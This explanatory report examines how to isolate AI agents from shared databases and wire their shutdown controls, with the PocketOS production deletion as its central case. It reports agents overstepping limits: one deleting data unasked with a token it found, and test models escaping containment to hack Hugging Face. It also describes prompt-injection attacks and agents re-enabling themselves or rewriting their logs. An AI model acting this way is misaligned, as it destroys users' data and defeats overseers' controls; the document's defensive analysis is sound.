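# Isolating AI systems from shared databases and connecting their shutdown and maintenance controls

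## AI agents, shared databases and the controls that stop them

An AI agent is a program in which an AI model chooses actions and carries them out through software tools, such as a command line, a web browser or a database connection. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes a loop in which a person states a task in ordinary language, and the model calls a tool, receives the result and calls the next tool until it has finished. Many companies now run agents on shared databases, which are data stores that their staff, websites and other programs also use. The live data in a shared database are the data the business is operating on now, as opposed to copies and test data.

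Designers of AI agents have to decide how far to isolate an agent from shared data and how to connect the controls people use to stop, repair or change it. These decisions are related because the controls are also software, with accounts, network connections and stored settings that are often part of systems the agent can reach.

### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS sells software that rental businesses, mostly car rental firms, use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. In April 2026 it kept its data with Railway, a cloud provider. On Friday 24 April its founder, Jer Crane, was using a coding agent, the AI code editor Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The next day Crane wrote an account of what had happened, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

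The agent was doing a routine job in staging, the rehearsal version of a system where developers test changes before customers see them, when it ran into a mismatched credential, the password, key or token that a system accepts as proof of the right to act. It decided to fix the problem by deleting a Railway volume, the block of storage that holds a database, although nobody had asked it to delete anything. This required a token for Railway's API, the interface through which other programs send commands to the provider. The agent searched for one and found it in a file unrelated to the job. Crane's company had created that token to add and remove custom domains, the web addresses of its services. The agent used it to send a single request containing the command `volumeDelete` and the identifier of a volume. Railway's API accepted the token and ran the command immediately.

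The volume held the live production database. By Crane's account, the deletion took nine seconds and also removed the backups attached to the volume. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed that deleting a staging volume would affect only staging. A model's later explanation is weak evidence of what led to its action. But the error is easy to make, because the identifier in the command was a string of letters and digits with nothing to mark it as production.

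On Saturday morning, rental firms had no record of the people arriving to collect vehicles. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day helping customers rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. He wrote that more than thirty hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the data.

The deleted data was recovered. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reported for ABC News that Crane and Railway both confirmed the recovery, which took about half an hour once Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, had stepped in. Tom's Hardware had earlier reported the data lost, but its follow-up, *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data back* (2026), described it as back, apparently in full. Two older accounts still in circulation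 are out of date on this point. Jacobs (2026), in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)*, reported a permanent loss covering the months since the last usable backup, and the OECD's incident monitor entry, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), lists significant data loss. The incident did cause an outage and a weekend of emergency work.

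Crane and Railway disagreed about the backups. Crane said that Railway stored them in the same volume as the data, so one deletion removed both, and he cited a line in Railway's documentation. *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, by Abdelwahab, gave Railway's version. The agent had used an older API route that performed a cascading delete, in which removing one record also removes the records that depend on it, and this made the backups look unavailable on the customer's screen. Railway also kept offsite disaster backups, whether or not the customer had configured any. The recovery supports Railway's account on the main point, since a usable copy survived. But the customer could not see that copy, and Railway did not confirm it existed for more than a day, so it did not help people at rental counters on Saturday.

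They also disagreed about the token. A token's scope is the set of actions and data it permits. Crane wrote that Railway's tokens had no scopes and that each one gave full administrative power. Abdelwahab listed four levels of access: a token for the whole account, one for a single workspace, one for a single project (which a customer could narrow to one environment, such as staging), and a separate sign-in method for outside apps, with detailed permissions granted by the user. The PocketOS token was the broadest kind. Abdelwahab conceded that Railway's token creation process had not made the choice obvious, and that the easiest route gave more access than the work required.

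The two descriptions differ less than they seem to. Abdelwahab's three kinds of token differ in which resources they cover. Crane wanted tokens that also differ in the operations they allow, so that a token for changing domains could not delete storage. The domains probably belonged to the production services, in which case even a token limited to that one project might have reached the production volume.

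### What the agent could reach, and what could reach the agent

Engineers use the term "blast radius" for everything that one mistake or one stolen credential can damage. In the PocketOS case, the task was in staging, but the credential covered every workspace in the account, so the size of the blast radius was not clear from the task. Crane said the backups had the same blast radius as the data they were meant to protect.

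There has to be an enforcement point between the agent and the volume, meaning software outside the AI model that every request must pass through and that can refuse it. Railway's API was such a point, and it worked as designed when it checked the token, found it valid and carried out the order. PocketOS had also given the agent written rules against destructive commands, but a written rule works only if the model follows it (other agents have deleted data under similar instructions). Christodorescu and colleagues explain the difference by comparison with computer hardware. A processor that refuses to execute data from a protected region of memory does so every time, whereas if a model refuses forbidden requests 99 per cent of the time, an attacker can look for the one per cent that succeed. Attackers usually do this through prompt injection, which means placing text in material that an AI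 reads, such as a web page or an email, so that the AI treats the text as an instruction.

A stop control is anything that lets people or automatic checks halt an agent or remove its power to act. Nine seconds is too short for a person to use one. A delay would have helped. When people deleted a volume through Railway's dashboard, it stayed recoverable for 48 hours, but the agent used the API, which had no such delay. Railway added one within days.

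A control path is the chain of networks, accounts, services and data through which a stop or maintenance command reaches its target. Repairs also depend on such a path. At PocketOS, the request for a repair went from Crane, through public messages on X, to Railway's chief executive, and then to whoever could reach the backups. The technical work took thirty minutes. Nearly all the rest of the delay came from getting the request to the right person, a step that no diagram of the database would have shown.

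### Four rules from 1975

Most of the ideas needed to analyze this accident are half a century old. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder set out eight design principles for protecting information on computers shared by many users who had reason to distrust each other. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) still treats these principles as the canonical reference. In *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (2025), Zhang, Su and colleagues argue that developers should apply them to AI agents deliberately and by name. Four of the eight apply to shared databases and stop controls.

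Least privilege is the rule that each program gets only the permissions its present task needs. Saltzer and Schroeder valued it mainly because it limits the damage from an accident or error. It also leaves fewer programs to examine after something has gone wrong, because fewer could have been responsible. The rule is harder to apply to agents because their tasks change. A phone app does one fixed job, so its developer can list the permissions in advance. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of an agent whose user tells it to post a comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a site where programmers keep code and track faults. The agent needs only to open that issue and write in the comment box. If the user then asks for a summary of the same issue, the agent needs a different set of permissions. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) therefore recommends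 that an agent's scope change with its task, and that the agent get explicit authorisation whenever it needs more access, rather than inherit whatever broad access someone set up at the start. The PocketOS agent instead got its broad access by finding it on a disk.

Complete mediation requires a system to check authority on every access to every object. Saltzer and Schroeder explicitly extended the rule beyond normal operation to startup, recovery, shutdown and maintenance, so it applies to stop controls as well as data. They were also wary of systems that save time by remembering the result of an earlier check. If someone withdraws a permission and the system keeps using the remembered result, the withdrawal has no effect. Similarly, revoking a credential, which means cancelling it before it expires, takes effect only when the systems that accept the credential check it again.

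Smith (2012), in *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles*, judged that modern networks had eroded this rule, because firewalls, mail filters and antivirus programs each make part of the decision and none has enough information to make all of it. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* instead calls for a check at every step of an agent's reasoning loop. In the PocketOS deletion, Railway checked the request, and it passed because the token was valid. This suggests that, under either view, checking requests protects little when the permissions granted are too broad.

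Under the rule of fail-safe defaults, a system denies all access except what is listed as permitted, rather than allowing everything except what is listed as forbidden. Saltzer and Schroeder reasoned that a mistake in a list of permissions tends to block something that should be allowed, so somebody complains and it gets fixed, whereas a mistake in a list of prohibitions allows something that should be refused and can go unnoticed for years. Crane's company used its token to change domains and had no occasion to learn that the token could also delete volumes.

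Smith noted that the original wording covers safety and control systems as well as access to files, and illustrated it with the back door of a shop, which stays locked against thieves but opens from the inside in an emergency. Engineers make a related distinction, saying that a system that loses contact with its controls fails closed if it stops acting and fails open if it carries on. As with the shop door, the safe choice depends on which danger the designer has in mind.

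The last of the four, least common mechanism, is the least familiar and applies most directly to shared databases. The principle is that designers should minimise the machinery that several users share and all depend on. Saltzer and Schroeder singled out mechanisms with shared variables, values that more than one program can read or change, because each is a possible path for information between users who should be separate. Smith illustrates this with two poorly shielded audio cables in one bundle, where a loud signal on one leaks into the other.

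A shared database is a large collection of shared variables, so one program may read and act on whatever another writes there. When an AI agent looks up a customer's order, it may also read a complaint the customer submitted earlier. If the complaint contains an instruction to the agent, the database has delivered a prompt injection. The agent can also affect other users of the database. If it changes a price, the price changes for the website, the accounts department and every program that uses that figure. If it overloads the database, they all have to wait.

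Saltzer and Schroeder worried chiefly about leaks and the difficulty of certifying one mechanism to the satisfaction of all its users. Applying the rule to breakdowns extends it slightly, though Smith's version already covers interference between users as well as unintended communication. The extension leads to the idea of a common-cause failure, in which one event disables both a system and its safeguard. Backups stored inside the volume they back up would be an example, and Crane thought he had discovered this arrangement.

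Companies have a good reason to break this rule when they share data. A shop's website and its warehouse use one order database because they have to agree on which orders exist. Users in 1975 shared machines because separate ones cost too much, and Smith observed that as prices fell, people came to follow the rule by default. But cheaper hardware does not remove the need for a shared order database. Saltzer and Schroeder offered their rules as warnings rather than absolute requirements. If a design violates one, they wanted somebody to look closely and decide whether the violation matters.

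### A refund agent and its off switch

A hypothetical shop keeps its orders in one database. The website adds new orders, the warehouse staff read them, and an AI agent handles refunds. The agent reads a customer's message, looks up the order, and decides whether the shop owes a refund. If so, it instructs an outside payment provider to send the money and records the refund next to the order. The manager wants to be able to turn the agent off, so a developer adds a settings table to the same database, with one row that sets the agent to "on" or "off". The program that runs the agent reads this row before each refund. A button on the manager's administration page changes the value.

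This design is reasonable and takes about an afternoon to build. Everyone knows where the switch is, and it needs no new service that could break down. The database can also check the switch and record the refund in a single transaction, which happens completely or not at all, so no refund is recorded after the manager has pressed the switch.

The first weakness is that the agent writes to the database that stores its own switch. If its credential covers all the tables, it can turn itself back on. A request to tidy up inconsistent settings could be enough to cause this without any intent on the agent's part, as could a sentence planted in a customer's message. Christodorescu and colleagues describe a similar attack on Amp, Sourcegraph's coding agent, in which a prompt injection led the agent to edit its own settings file and add commands to the list it could run without approval. Saltzer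 and Schroeder's method for finding out whether a person can read a file uncovers such gaps. It checks whether the person has access, then whether the person can change the rule that governs access, then who can change the rule about changing that rule, and so on. The refund agent passes the first check because it cannot issue refunds while the switch is off, but it fails the second because it can change the switch.

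Narrower permissions would close that gap but leave others open. Suppose the database stops responding, perhaps because the agent itself has sent it a very heavy query. When the manager presses the button, the page cannot save the change, and the program around the agent cannot read the row. If the program fails open, using the last value it read, it can keep instructing the payment provider, which is a separate company and doesn't need the shop's database to work. If it fails closed, refunds stop whenever the database is briefly unavailable, and customers wait for their money. This is a common-cause failure, because the agent and its off switch both depend on the database, and the shop can only choose between failing open and failing closed.

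Restoring a database from a backup can also turn a stopped agent back on if its off switch is stored in that database. Suppose the manager turns the agent off on Tuesday because it has been paying out too much, and on Wednesday somebody deletes the database by accident. When the staff restore Monday's backup, they recover the orders but also reset the switch to "on". A backup as old as the one Crane first used would return every setting to its value from three months earlier.

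The switch also stops only the programs that check it, and turning it off doesn't revoke any credentials. If the agent has a general command line and can find the payment provider's key in a file, it can send money without checking the row, much as the PocketOS agent bypassed the delay in Railway's dashboard. Revoking the key would prevent this, but the payment provider holds the list of valid keys, so the command has to go through a different control path. If the manager presses the button after a refund has been sent but before the order is updated, somebody has to decide what to do about the unfinished update.

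Finally, the agent's instructions, its refund limit and the log of its actions may well be stored in the same database. Maintenance access is the right to change an AI's instructions, permissions, software or safeguards. In this shop, anyone who can write to the settings table has much of that access, perhaps including the agent. The log is hard to trust for a similar reason. Saltzer and Schroeder doubted the value of recording break-ins on the same machine that was broken into, because a capable intruder could erase the record.

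Designers take three positions on how much access AI agents should have to shared databases. The strictest would keep agents off live databases and have them work on copies or test data. The second would give agents live access but use enforcement points outside the model to block anything the task does not require. The third would let agents write to live data and focus on making every change reversible. Designers also differ on stop controls. Some would build a separate control path with its own accounts, network and storage, so that a failure of the main system cannot disable the controls too. Others would build the controls into the platform on which the agent already runs, because every request passes through it and staff already know how to use them.

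## The case for keeping AI agents off live databases

An AI agent cannot destroy, leak or corrupt live data if it has no path to that data, meaning no network connection, account or credential through which the agent, or somebody who has taken control of it, could reach it. The case for the strictest position on data access rests almost entirely on this. If the agent works on a copy, nobody has to estimate how often a model misreads a task or obeys a planted instruction, because its mistakes don't affect the live data.

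In *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025), the database company Supabase advises developers never to connect an agent directly to production data, and to use development databases or copies with the identifying details disguised instead. Neon, another database host, gives much the same advice. Both companies maintain MCP servers, which let models query databases through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools. They are therefore warning customers about a use of their own products. Supabase does make an exception for AI platforms with "extremely strict controls".

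### Five harms

Data destruction is the easiest harm to notice. PocketOS's customers knew about their data loss by Saturday morning, and the data was restored from a surviving copy. The other four harms can go on for months before anyone checks.

An AI agent can expose private data without deleting anything, and the attacker needs no stolen password. In a demonstration by the firm General Analysis, an attacker typed instructions into an ordinary text field of an app. When a developer later asked an agent to read those records, the agent followed the instructions, fetched private data from elsewhere in the database and wrote it into a field the attacker could see. The database's rules about which rows each user may read stayed in force, but the agent's connection had higher privileges than an ordinary user's. Security engineers call a program in this position a confused deputy. Supabase knew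 of no customer who had lost data this way. Its response to the demonstration cited the programmer Simon Willison's analysis that such a leak requires an agent to have access to private data, text from untrusted sources and a way to send information out.

Silent corruption leaves a wrong value that looks right. If the shop's refund agent records £400 where it paid £40, the accounts program will add up the £400 without raising an error. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) measured how such errors build up. The study gave 19 models pairs of editing tasks in which the second task undoes the first, such as splitting an accounting ledger into separate files by category and then merging them. A perfect editor would end up with the original document. After twenty edits, three of the best models of the time (Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT 5.4)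 had damaged a quarter of the content on average.

That figure is not an estimate for databases. In the main experiment the models rewrote whole files, whereas an agent working on a database usually changes a few named rows. The models also did better on database files than on most kinds of document, and stronger models have since replaced them. The pattern over time matters more for database owners, because a short trial would have missed most of the damage. After two edits, the same three models had lost only 3 to 6 per cent.

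Hostile text can reach an agent long after the attacker has gone. *What If Prompt Injection Never Left?* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents in simulated shopping, travel and finance businesses. In each test an attacker made a request, and the agent might save something from it in its memory, its files or the data of a connected application. The researchers then discarded the conversation and started a new session with an innocent request. Across five models, the planted text achieved the attacker's aim in 42 per cent of cases. False facts worked more often (74 per cent) than attempts to redirect the agent's actions (36 per cent) or change its preferences (7 per cent). The most vulnerable model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, was also on average the most reliable at saving and retrieving information, an ability businesses would want.

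Stored text can mislead an AI agent even when it contains no instructions. In *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent* (2026), researchers put forged records into an issue tracker, a laboratory notebook and a policy archive. When the main model read these stores itself, it accepted the forgery in none of 59 trials. When it sent a second agent to read them and report back, it accepted the forgery in 32 of 60. Testing one model against forged records therefore reveals little about a system in which several agents pass summaries to each other.

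Finally, many agents store lessons from past tasks to guide later ones, and a bad lesson can make them repeat mistakes. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) describes how such a lesson can return after it is deleted. The lesson leads the agent to act wrongly, the wrong actions enter its records, and the agent may draw the same lesson when it next learns from those records. In all four settings the researchers compared, agents that kept only the raw records and worked out fresh guidance for each task did better than agents that kept their lessons, by 3 to 28 percentage points. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025) had earlier found that errors in a driving agent's stored experience carried over into later tasks.

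Such errors are hard for the agent to catch because it treats the stored value as evidence. *MemDoctor* (2026) altered values in an agent's memory, which raised its rate of wrong answers by 43 percentage points. The agent cited the altered record in 97 per cent of those wrong answers. When the model was asked to diagnose the problem without being told that an answer was wrong, it found no fault in two thirds of cases. These experiments used the agent's private memory, but a refund agent that looks up its own past decisions in the order database also treats any earlier errors as evidence. Staff may correct some of these errors while other programs copy the rest.

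### Copies, one-way transfers and separate networks

The simplest isolated design is a read-only replica, a second database server that copies the first. The primary server, which accepts changes, writes each one to a log and streams the log to the replica. The replica applies the changes in the same order and refuses changes from any other source. The agent gets a credential for the replica only, so it cannot delete or corrupt the live data. A very heavy query slows the replica instead of the shop's website.

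An agent reading from a replica can still disclose customer data, because the replica holds every customer's real details. The replica also copies any hostile text from the primary. Supabase offers a read-only mode but still ranks prompt injection as the main danger in that mode. The company has tried wrapping query results in warnings to the model and using a second model to spot dangerous content, and found that both reduced the risk without removing it. A replica cannot replace a backup, because it repeats deletions made on the primary.

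Giving an agent a masked copy of the database addresses the risk of disclosing personal details. Before the agent connects, a program copies the database and replaces names, addresses and card numbers with invented ones. It has to replace each customer's details in the same way in every table, or the orders will no longer match the people who placed them. Free text is harder to mask because a complaint may mention a neighbour or an illness in words that no rule about columns will catch. Free text is also where an attacker would put an instruction to the agent. Deleting it solves both problems but leaves nothing for an agent whose job is to read complaints.

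Synthetic data go further by replacing real records with fictional ones that a program generates with the same structure. These records expose no real customers and contain no messages from attackers, provided the generator does not reproduce its source material. Developers can let an agent work freely on such data with little worry, but invented records tend to lack the unusual cases that cause real faults.

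One-way transfer comes from operational technology, the computers that run physical plant such as pumps, turbines and production lines. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight other agencies recommend it in *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). A program inside the plant's network selects the readings or summaries that the AI needs and pushes them out to a staging buffer, a store between the plant's network and the AI's that keeps an audit record of what passed through. The AI reads from the buffer. Because every transfer starts inside the plant's network, the plant does not have to accept incoming connections from the AI, and an intruder who takes over the AI gains no permanent route into the plant. Some plants enforce the direction with a data diode, a device that can physically carry signals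 only one way. The agencies also accept brokered designs, in which an intermediary passes on the data the AI needs.

The shop could copy the pattern with a job that runs every few minutes and exports the open refund requests, along with each order's value and delivery status. The agent could not damage the order database, and it could leak only what the job had exported. If the export includes customers' messages, hostile text in them could still influence the agent. A power station that exports only temperature readings avoids this problem because the readings contain no text.

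All these designs fail if the agent can also reach the original. The PocketOS agent was working in staging when it found a token that gave access to production. Separation therefore has to cover accounts and networks as well as data. The agent's workspace goes in a different cloud account from production, with no production credentials on its disks and no network route between it and production. This keeps a mistaken or hijacked agent away from live data, but it does not protect the data in whatever copy the agent receives.

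An OpenAI test in 2026 exposed a limit to this kind of separation. According to a notice of 24 July from the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), a signals intelligence and cyber security agency, OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, on a benchmark. The models reached the internet partly by finding and exploiting a previously unknown flaw in third-party software that OpenAI hosted internally. They then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where researchers share AI models, to look for the benchmark's solution. OpenAI had deliberately switched off its usual safeguards, and the task called for hacking, so the test is better evidence of what such models can do than of what a refund agent is likely to try. Still, it weakens the claim that isolation works however capable the model is, because in practice isolation means only that the agent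 can't find a path to the database, and better models find more paths.

Logs that the agent cannot write prevent none of the five harms directly, but staff can use them to find which records the agent read or changed, the first step in repairing silent corruption. A recorder outside the agent receives a copy of every tool call and adds it to storage in a separate account, where the agent has no permission to alter earlier entries. An agent's own transcript of its session is a poor substitute. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) reports tests in which the coding agents Claude Code and Codex CLI could rewrite their own transcripts when they ran with permission checks bypassed, and a resumed session loaded the transcript without checking it. Deleting a note from an agent's memory file did not remove the note from the transcript, so hostile text and old errors can survive there too. However, an outside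 recorder misses any action that does not pass through it.

### How firmly the agencies recommend isolation

In May 2026, six cyber security agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom issued the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. Its main advice is that organisations should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never give them broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems. Taken literally, this rules out the refund agent, which reads customers' details and pays out money.

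The detailed recommendations are less strict. The agencies want isolated agents, separate domains for high-risk ones and no write access to logs. But they also want a person to approve the deletion of critical records, and they describe how to increase an agent's access and independence in stages. Those measures would be unnecessary if agents never touched live systems, so the guidance is closer to a strong presumption against live access than to a ban. The agencies intend it to hold until security practices and standards mature. In its July notice, the Australian Signals Directorate advised organisations to begin with lower-risk uses before expanding, whereas the May text had treated low risk as a limit.

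The May guidance is advice with no legal force of its own, and it uses invented scenarios instead of case histories to support its recommendation. In one, a malicious insider asks a software-update agent to install a patch and clean up the firewall logs at the same time, and the agent does both because its permissions allow it. The scenario is believable but doesn't show how often such things happen, so the recommendation rests on the agencies' judgement.

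The December 2025 principles are more specific about design and less forceful. CISA and its partners "encourage" push-based designs, tell operators to "prefer" push-based or brokered ones that grant no persistent inbound access, and state that all of the guidance is voluntary. They place language models mainly in the business network, where the models may work on data exported from the plant. Their firmest statement is that such models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions. They don't forbid AI from controlling equipment, but they want a person involved and a way to fall back to conventional automation or manual operation. They also tell operators to ask first whether an established technology would do the job. They wrote the principles for places where a wrong command can injure someone, so a company that applies them to an order database is using a standard meant for greater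 dangers.

### What isolation costs

A replica can give an agent stale data because most replicas run slightly behind the primary, and the gap tends to grow when the primary is busy. If a clerk refunds an order and the agent reads the replica before the change arrives, the agent may recommend a second refund. The primary can wait for the replica to apply each change before confirming it. This closes the gap but slows every write, and a stalled replica can then hold up the live system it was meant to protect. It takes less overhead to let the agent read old data and have the program that carries out the refund check the live order first.

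Keeping an agent off the live database can make debugging harder, even when the age of the data is not the problem. *Where LLM Agents Get Stuck Debugging Databases* (Pinto, 2026) followed a coding agent, Claude Code, as it investigated eight database faults over ten days in a large technology company's system for sending marketing messages by WhatsApp, text and email. The agent could read all the code and run a local copy, but it had to write queries for a person to run on the production database. Five of the faults occurred only when many processes worked on the database at once, and in all five the agent's first diagnosis or fix was wrong. Missing access to the live system was the sole cause in one case, and in the other four it contributed alongside an error in the agent's reasoning.

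Much of the missing evidence concerned locks, which one operation places temporarily on a row to make others wait. A lock may last less than a second, so it had often gone by the time somebody ran the query. The local copy could hold as much data as production but could not recreate the traffic that produced the conflicts. Even a proper replica would not have helped much, because it receives changes to the data but does not show which operations on the primary are waiting for each other. During one fault, the agent had to write a small monitoring program, which the team released to production to see the locks. Each wrong fix required another release, which took about twelve minutes to go through the pipeline, and then a wait to see whether the fault came back.

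This is one team's experience, and Pinto both directed the agent and classified its errors. The team did not compare the agent with one that had full access. A cheaper open-weights model handled about 79 per cent of the calls. A stronger model might have avoided some of the false starts, but it could not have read a lock that no longer existed.

Pinto proposes a read-only, audited interface for questions about the live system, a recorder that continuously saves lock waits and full error reports, and a way to replay production traffic in a test environment. The paper does not conclude that companies should give agents production credentials. The recorder fits the strict position well because it could send its findings out to the agent, as a plant sends out its temperature readings. Part of the problem in this case came from exporting too little of the right evidence.

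Another objection is that copying data to protect it creates more places it can be stolen from. Every replica, export and buffer needs its own access rules, and when a customer asks the shop to erase their details, somebody has to find every copy. CISA and its partners warn that collecting a plant's data in one place can help an attacker plan a more damaging strike. They also advise against exposing production data in test environments, so a company that gives its agent an unmasked copy in a test environment follows one part of their guidance and breaks another. Supporters of the strict position can reply that a copy should contain only the fields the task needs, with the rest masked, and should expire when the task ends. This is sound, but the agent may turn out to need a field that was removed.

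The hardest objection to answer is that many useful tasks end in a change to live data. An agent working on a replica cannot issue a refund or repair a damaged table. The usual reply is to have the agent recommend a change and a person or conventional program make it. CISA and its partners suggest this for AI that gives advice, whose recommendations can go through a plant's existing procedure for approving changes. This arrangement keeps the agent's credentials away from the data, but a reviewer can still miss a bad recommendation. Supabase recommends manual approval of each tool call and expects people to tire of it.

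In the team that Pinto studied, the agent had no direct access to the production database, and a second developer had to approve every code change. The wrong fixes still went out. One was meant to help the program recover from a deadlock, in which two operations each wait for a lock the other holds, but it discarded unsaved work whenever it retried. Keeping the agent off the production database did not stop its code from running against it, and the local copy could not reproduce the production load under which the deadlocks appeared.

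## The case for narrow access enforced outside the AI

A refund changes live data, so an agent confined to a copy of the data can only recommend a refund. Under the middle position on data access, the agent may issue the refund itself if an enforcement point it cannot alter checks each request and refuses anything the task does not need. Supporters of this position expect the model to make mistakes and sometimes obey an attacker, so they try to ensure that a bad request either fails or does little damage.

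Most shops already limit what their staff can do. A clerk can refund a jumper but cannot download the customer list, and a large refund needs the manager's key. Microsoft's *Least privilege for AI agents* (2026) applies the same principle to AI agents. It warns that an agent without a managed identity and a narrow role may read or change sensitive data its owner never meant it to touch, and that companies are giving agents new powers faster than they are adapting their permission systems.

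### The confused deputy

The usual argument for outside checks starts from the confused deputy problem, which the programmer Norm Hardy named in 1988. Hardy's example was a compiler, a program that turns source code into something a computer can run, on a machine that many customers shared. The compiler had permission to write in the system directory where it kept its usage statistics, which also held the billing records. Users could choose where the compiler saved its debugging notes. One user gave the name of the billing file, and the compiler overwrote the bills. The user didn't have permission to change that file, but the compiler had it for a different purpose. Nothing in the request showed whose permission the compiler was using.

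AI agents are especially prone to this. Hardy's compiler received an explicit file name, whereas an attack on an agent can arrive anywhere in the documents and emails it reads, as *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) points out in a review of 89 sources. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) gave a similar diagnosis in December 2025 in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, which contrasts prompt injection with an older attack where somebody types database commands into a web form and the software runs them. Programmers can prevent the older attack by sending the command and the user's text to the database separately. A language model receives instructions and other text as one stream and has no built-in way to tell them apart, so the NCSC calls it an "inherently confusable deputy". The agency advises designers to reduce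 the likelihood and impact of an attack, and says a language model may be the wrong tool for a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks*.

In the General Analysis demonstration, an attacker's support ticket led a developer's agent to disclose private rows. This follows Hardy's pattern because the agent used its own right to read the whole database on the attacker's behalf. A model that ignored the ticket would have prevented the leak. A connection that could read only the tickets would also have prevented it, however the model behaved. Surapani and colleagues conclude more generally that the severity of an injection depends on the authority the agent holds at that moment, rather than on how clever the attacker's text is.

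Telling a model its permissions and asking it to respect them is simpler than enforcing them outside the model, but many models still break them. *Benchmarking Text-to-SQL under Role-Based Access Control* (Fei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach with 21,502 cases across 53 databases. Each case paired a question with a job role, such as sales analyst, and a list of the columns and operations open to that role. Many models that wrote good queries without restrictions often wrote forbidden ones when given restrictions, especially models with downloadable weights. Some reasoned correctly about the rules and then wrote a query that broke them. Further training and worked examples helped only a little.

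Fei and colleagues conclude that the database should enforce access limits, but they note that when it blocks a query, the person who asked gets no answer, even if a permitted query would have given one. Some databases hide the forbidden values without returning an error, so the person may mistake an incomplete result for a complete one.

### Permissions for the refund agent

In the earlier example, the refund agent could instruct the payment provider directly, and its credential might give it access to every table in the shop's database. A developer could instead set up six layers of permissions. The details are for PostgreSQL, a widely used open-source database, but its main competitors have similar features.

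The agent first needs its own role, which is a database account with its own list of permissions. The role `refund_agent` can read orders and customers' messages and add rows to the refunds table. If the agent tries to delete the orders table, or to change the setting that holds its off switch, the database returns an error. But permissions on whole tables are coarse. The agent can still read every customer's home address, because the addresses are in the orders table.

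A view, which is a stored query that programs read as if it were a table, can hide columns such as home addresses. For example, a view might show only the order number, customer number, items, price and delivery status. If the role has no permission on the other columns, it can't read home addresses, but it can still look up a stranger's purchases. Hidden values can also be worked out from visible columns. Fei and colleagues give the example of a salary, which anyone can calculate from an hourly wage and the hours worked.

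To keep the agent away from strangers' purchases, the developer adds a row-level rule, which ties what the agent can read to the customer it is serving:

```sql
ALTER TABLE orders ENABLE ROW LEVEL SECURITY;

CREATE POLICY own_orders ON orders
  FOR SELECT TO refund_agent
  USING (customer_id = current_customer());
```

PostgreSQL applies the condition in the last line to every read the role makes, whatever query the agent writes, so a query for another customer's orders returns nothing. The shop has to write the function `current_customer()`, which must identify the customer from their login. A common shortcut is to store the customer's number in a session setting, but an agent that writes its own queries could change that setting with one command.

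Views can also bypass the row rules. By default, a PostgreSQL view reads the table with the permissions of the view's owner, and the row rules do not normally apply to a table's owner. A view that a developer added to protect addresses can therefore expose every customer's orders. To prevent this, the developer has to set the view to use the agent's permissions. Even when the row rules work, they control only which orders the agent sees, so the agent could still record a £5,000 refund on the customer's own £50 order.

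To prevent that, the developer withdraws the role's permission to write to the refunds table and instead lets it run one stored procedure, a small program inside the database that can run with its owner's permissions. The procedure takes an order number and an amount. It locks the order so that two simultaneous requests cannot both pass, checks that the order belongs to the current customer, and adds up any earlier refunds. If the amount is over £50, or the new total would exceed the price paid, the procedure stops with an error. Otherwise it records the refund, and a separate payment program, the only one with the payment provider's key, sends the money.

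The procedure must check ownership because it has more authority than the agent that calls it, which makes it a deputy too. Without the check, the agent could give it a stranger's order number, just as Hardy's user gave the compiler the name of the billing file. Even with the check, the procedure will approve a £45 refund for an intact lamp if the customer says it arrived broken.

An attacker who finds a message that works will probably send it again from other accounts, so the shop can set a rate limit of 20 refunds an hour across all customers. Together with the £50 cap, this limits the shop's losses to £1,000 an hour, or £15,000 if an attack starts at six in the evening and nobody looks until nine the next morning. The shop can calculate this without estimating how often the model fails, which is much of the appeal of the middle position. But false refunds below the limit still go through,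 and honest customers may have to wait if a faulty batch of lamps leads to thirty real claims in an hour.

All these limits depend on the agent using the right account, and the PocketOS agent went beyond its task by finding a token with too much access. The last layer therefore keeps credentials away from the model. A proxy, which is a program between the agent and the database, obtains a credential for each conversation, attaches it to the agent's requests and passes back only the results. If the agent receives a request for its password, it has none to reveal. The credential expires after a few minutes, so a thief who finds it in a log the next day cannot use it. The expiry time also affects how fast people can stop the agent. The proxy still forwards any harmful request that the other layers allow.

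*Agyn* (Benkovich and Valkov, 2026) describes a platform that handles credentials in a similar way. The agent runs in one container, an isolated environment with its own files, and its tools run in neighbouring containers that hold the keys the tools need. The platform gives each agent a new identity when it starts and deletes that identity when it stops. Internal services use the identity to authorise each request. The developers are describing their own product, and they did not test it against attacks.

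### Five levels of least privilege

Database permissions limit only part of what an agent can do, because many agents can also use email, files or the web. Surapani and colleagues distinguish five levels at which designers can apply least privilege: the tools an agent can see, whether the current step needs a tool call, the call's arguments, the data it returns, and the authority passed to other agents.

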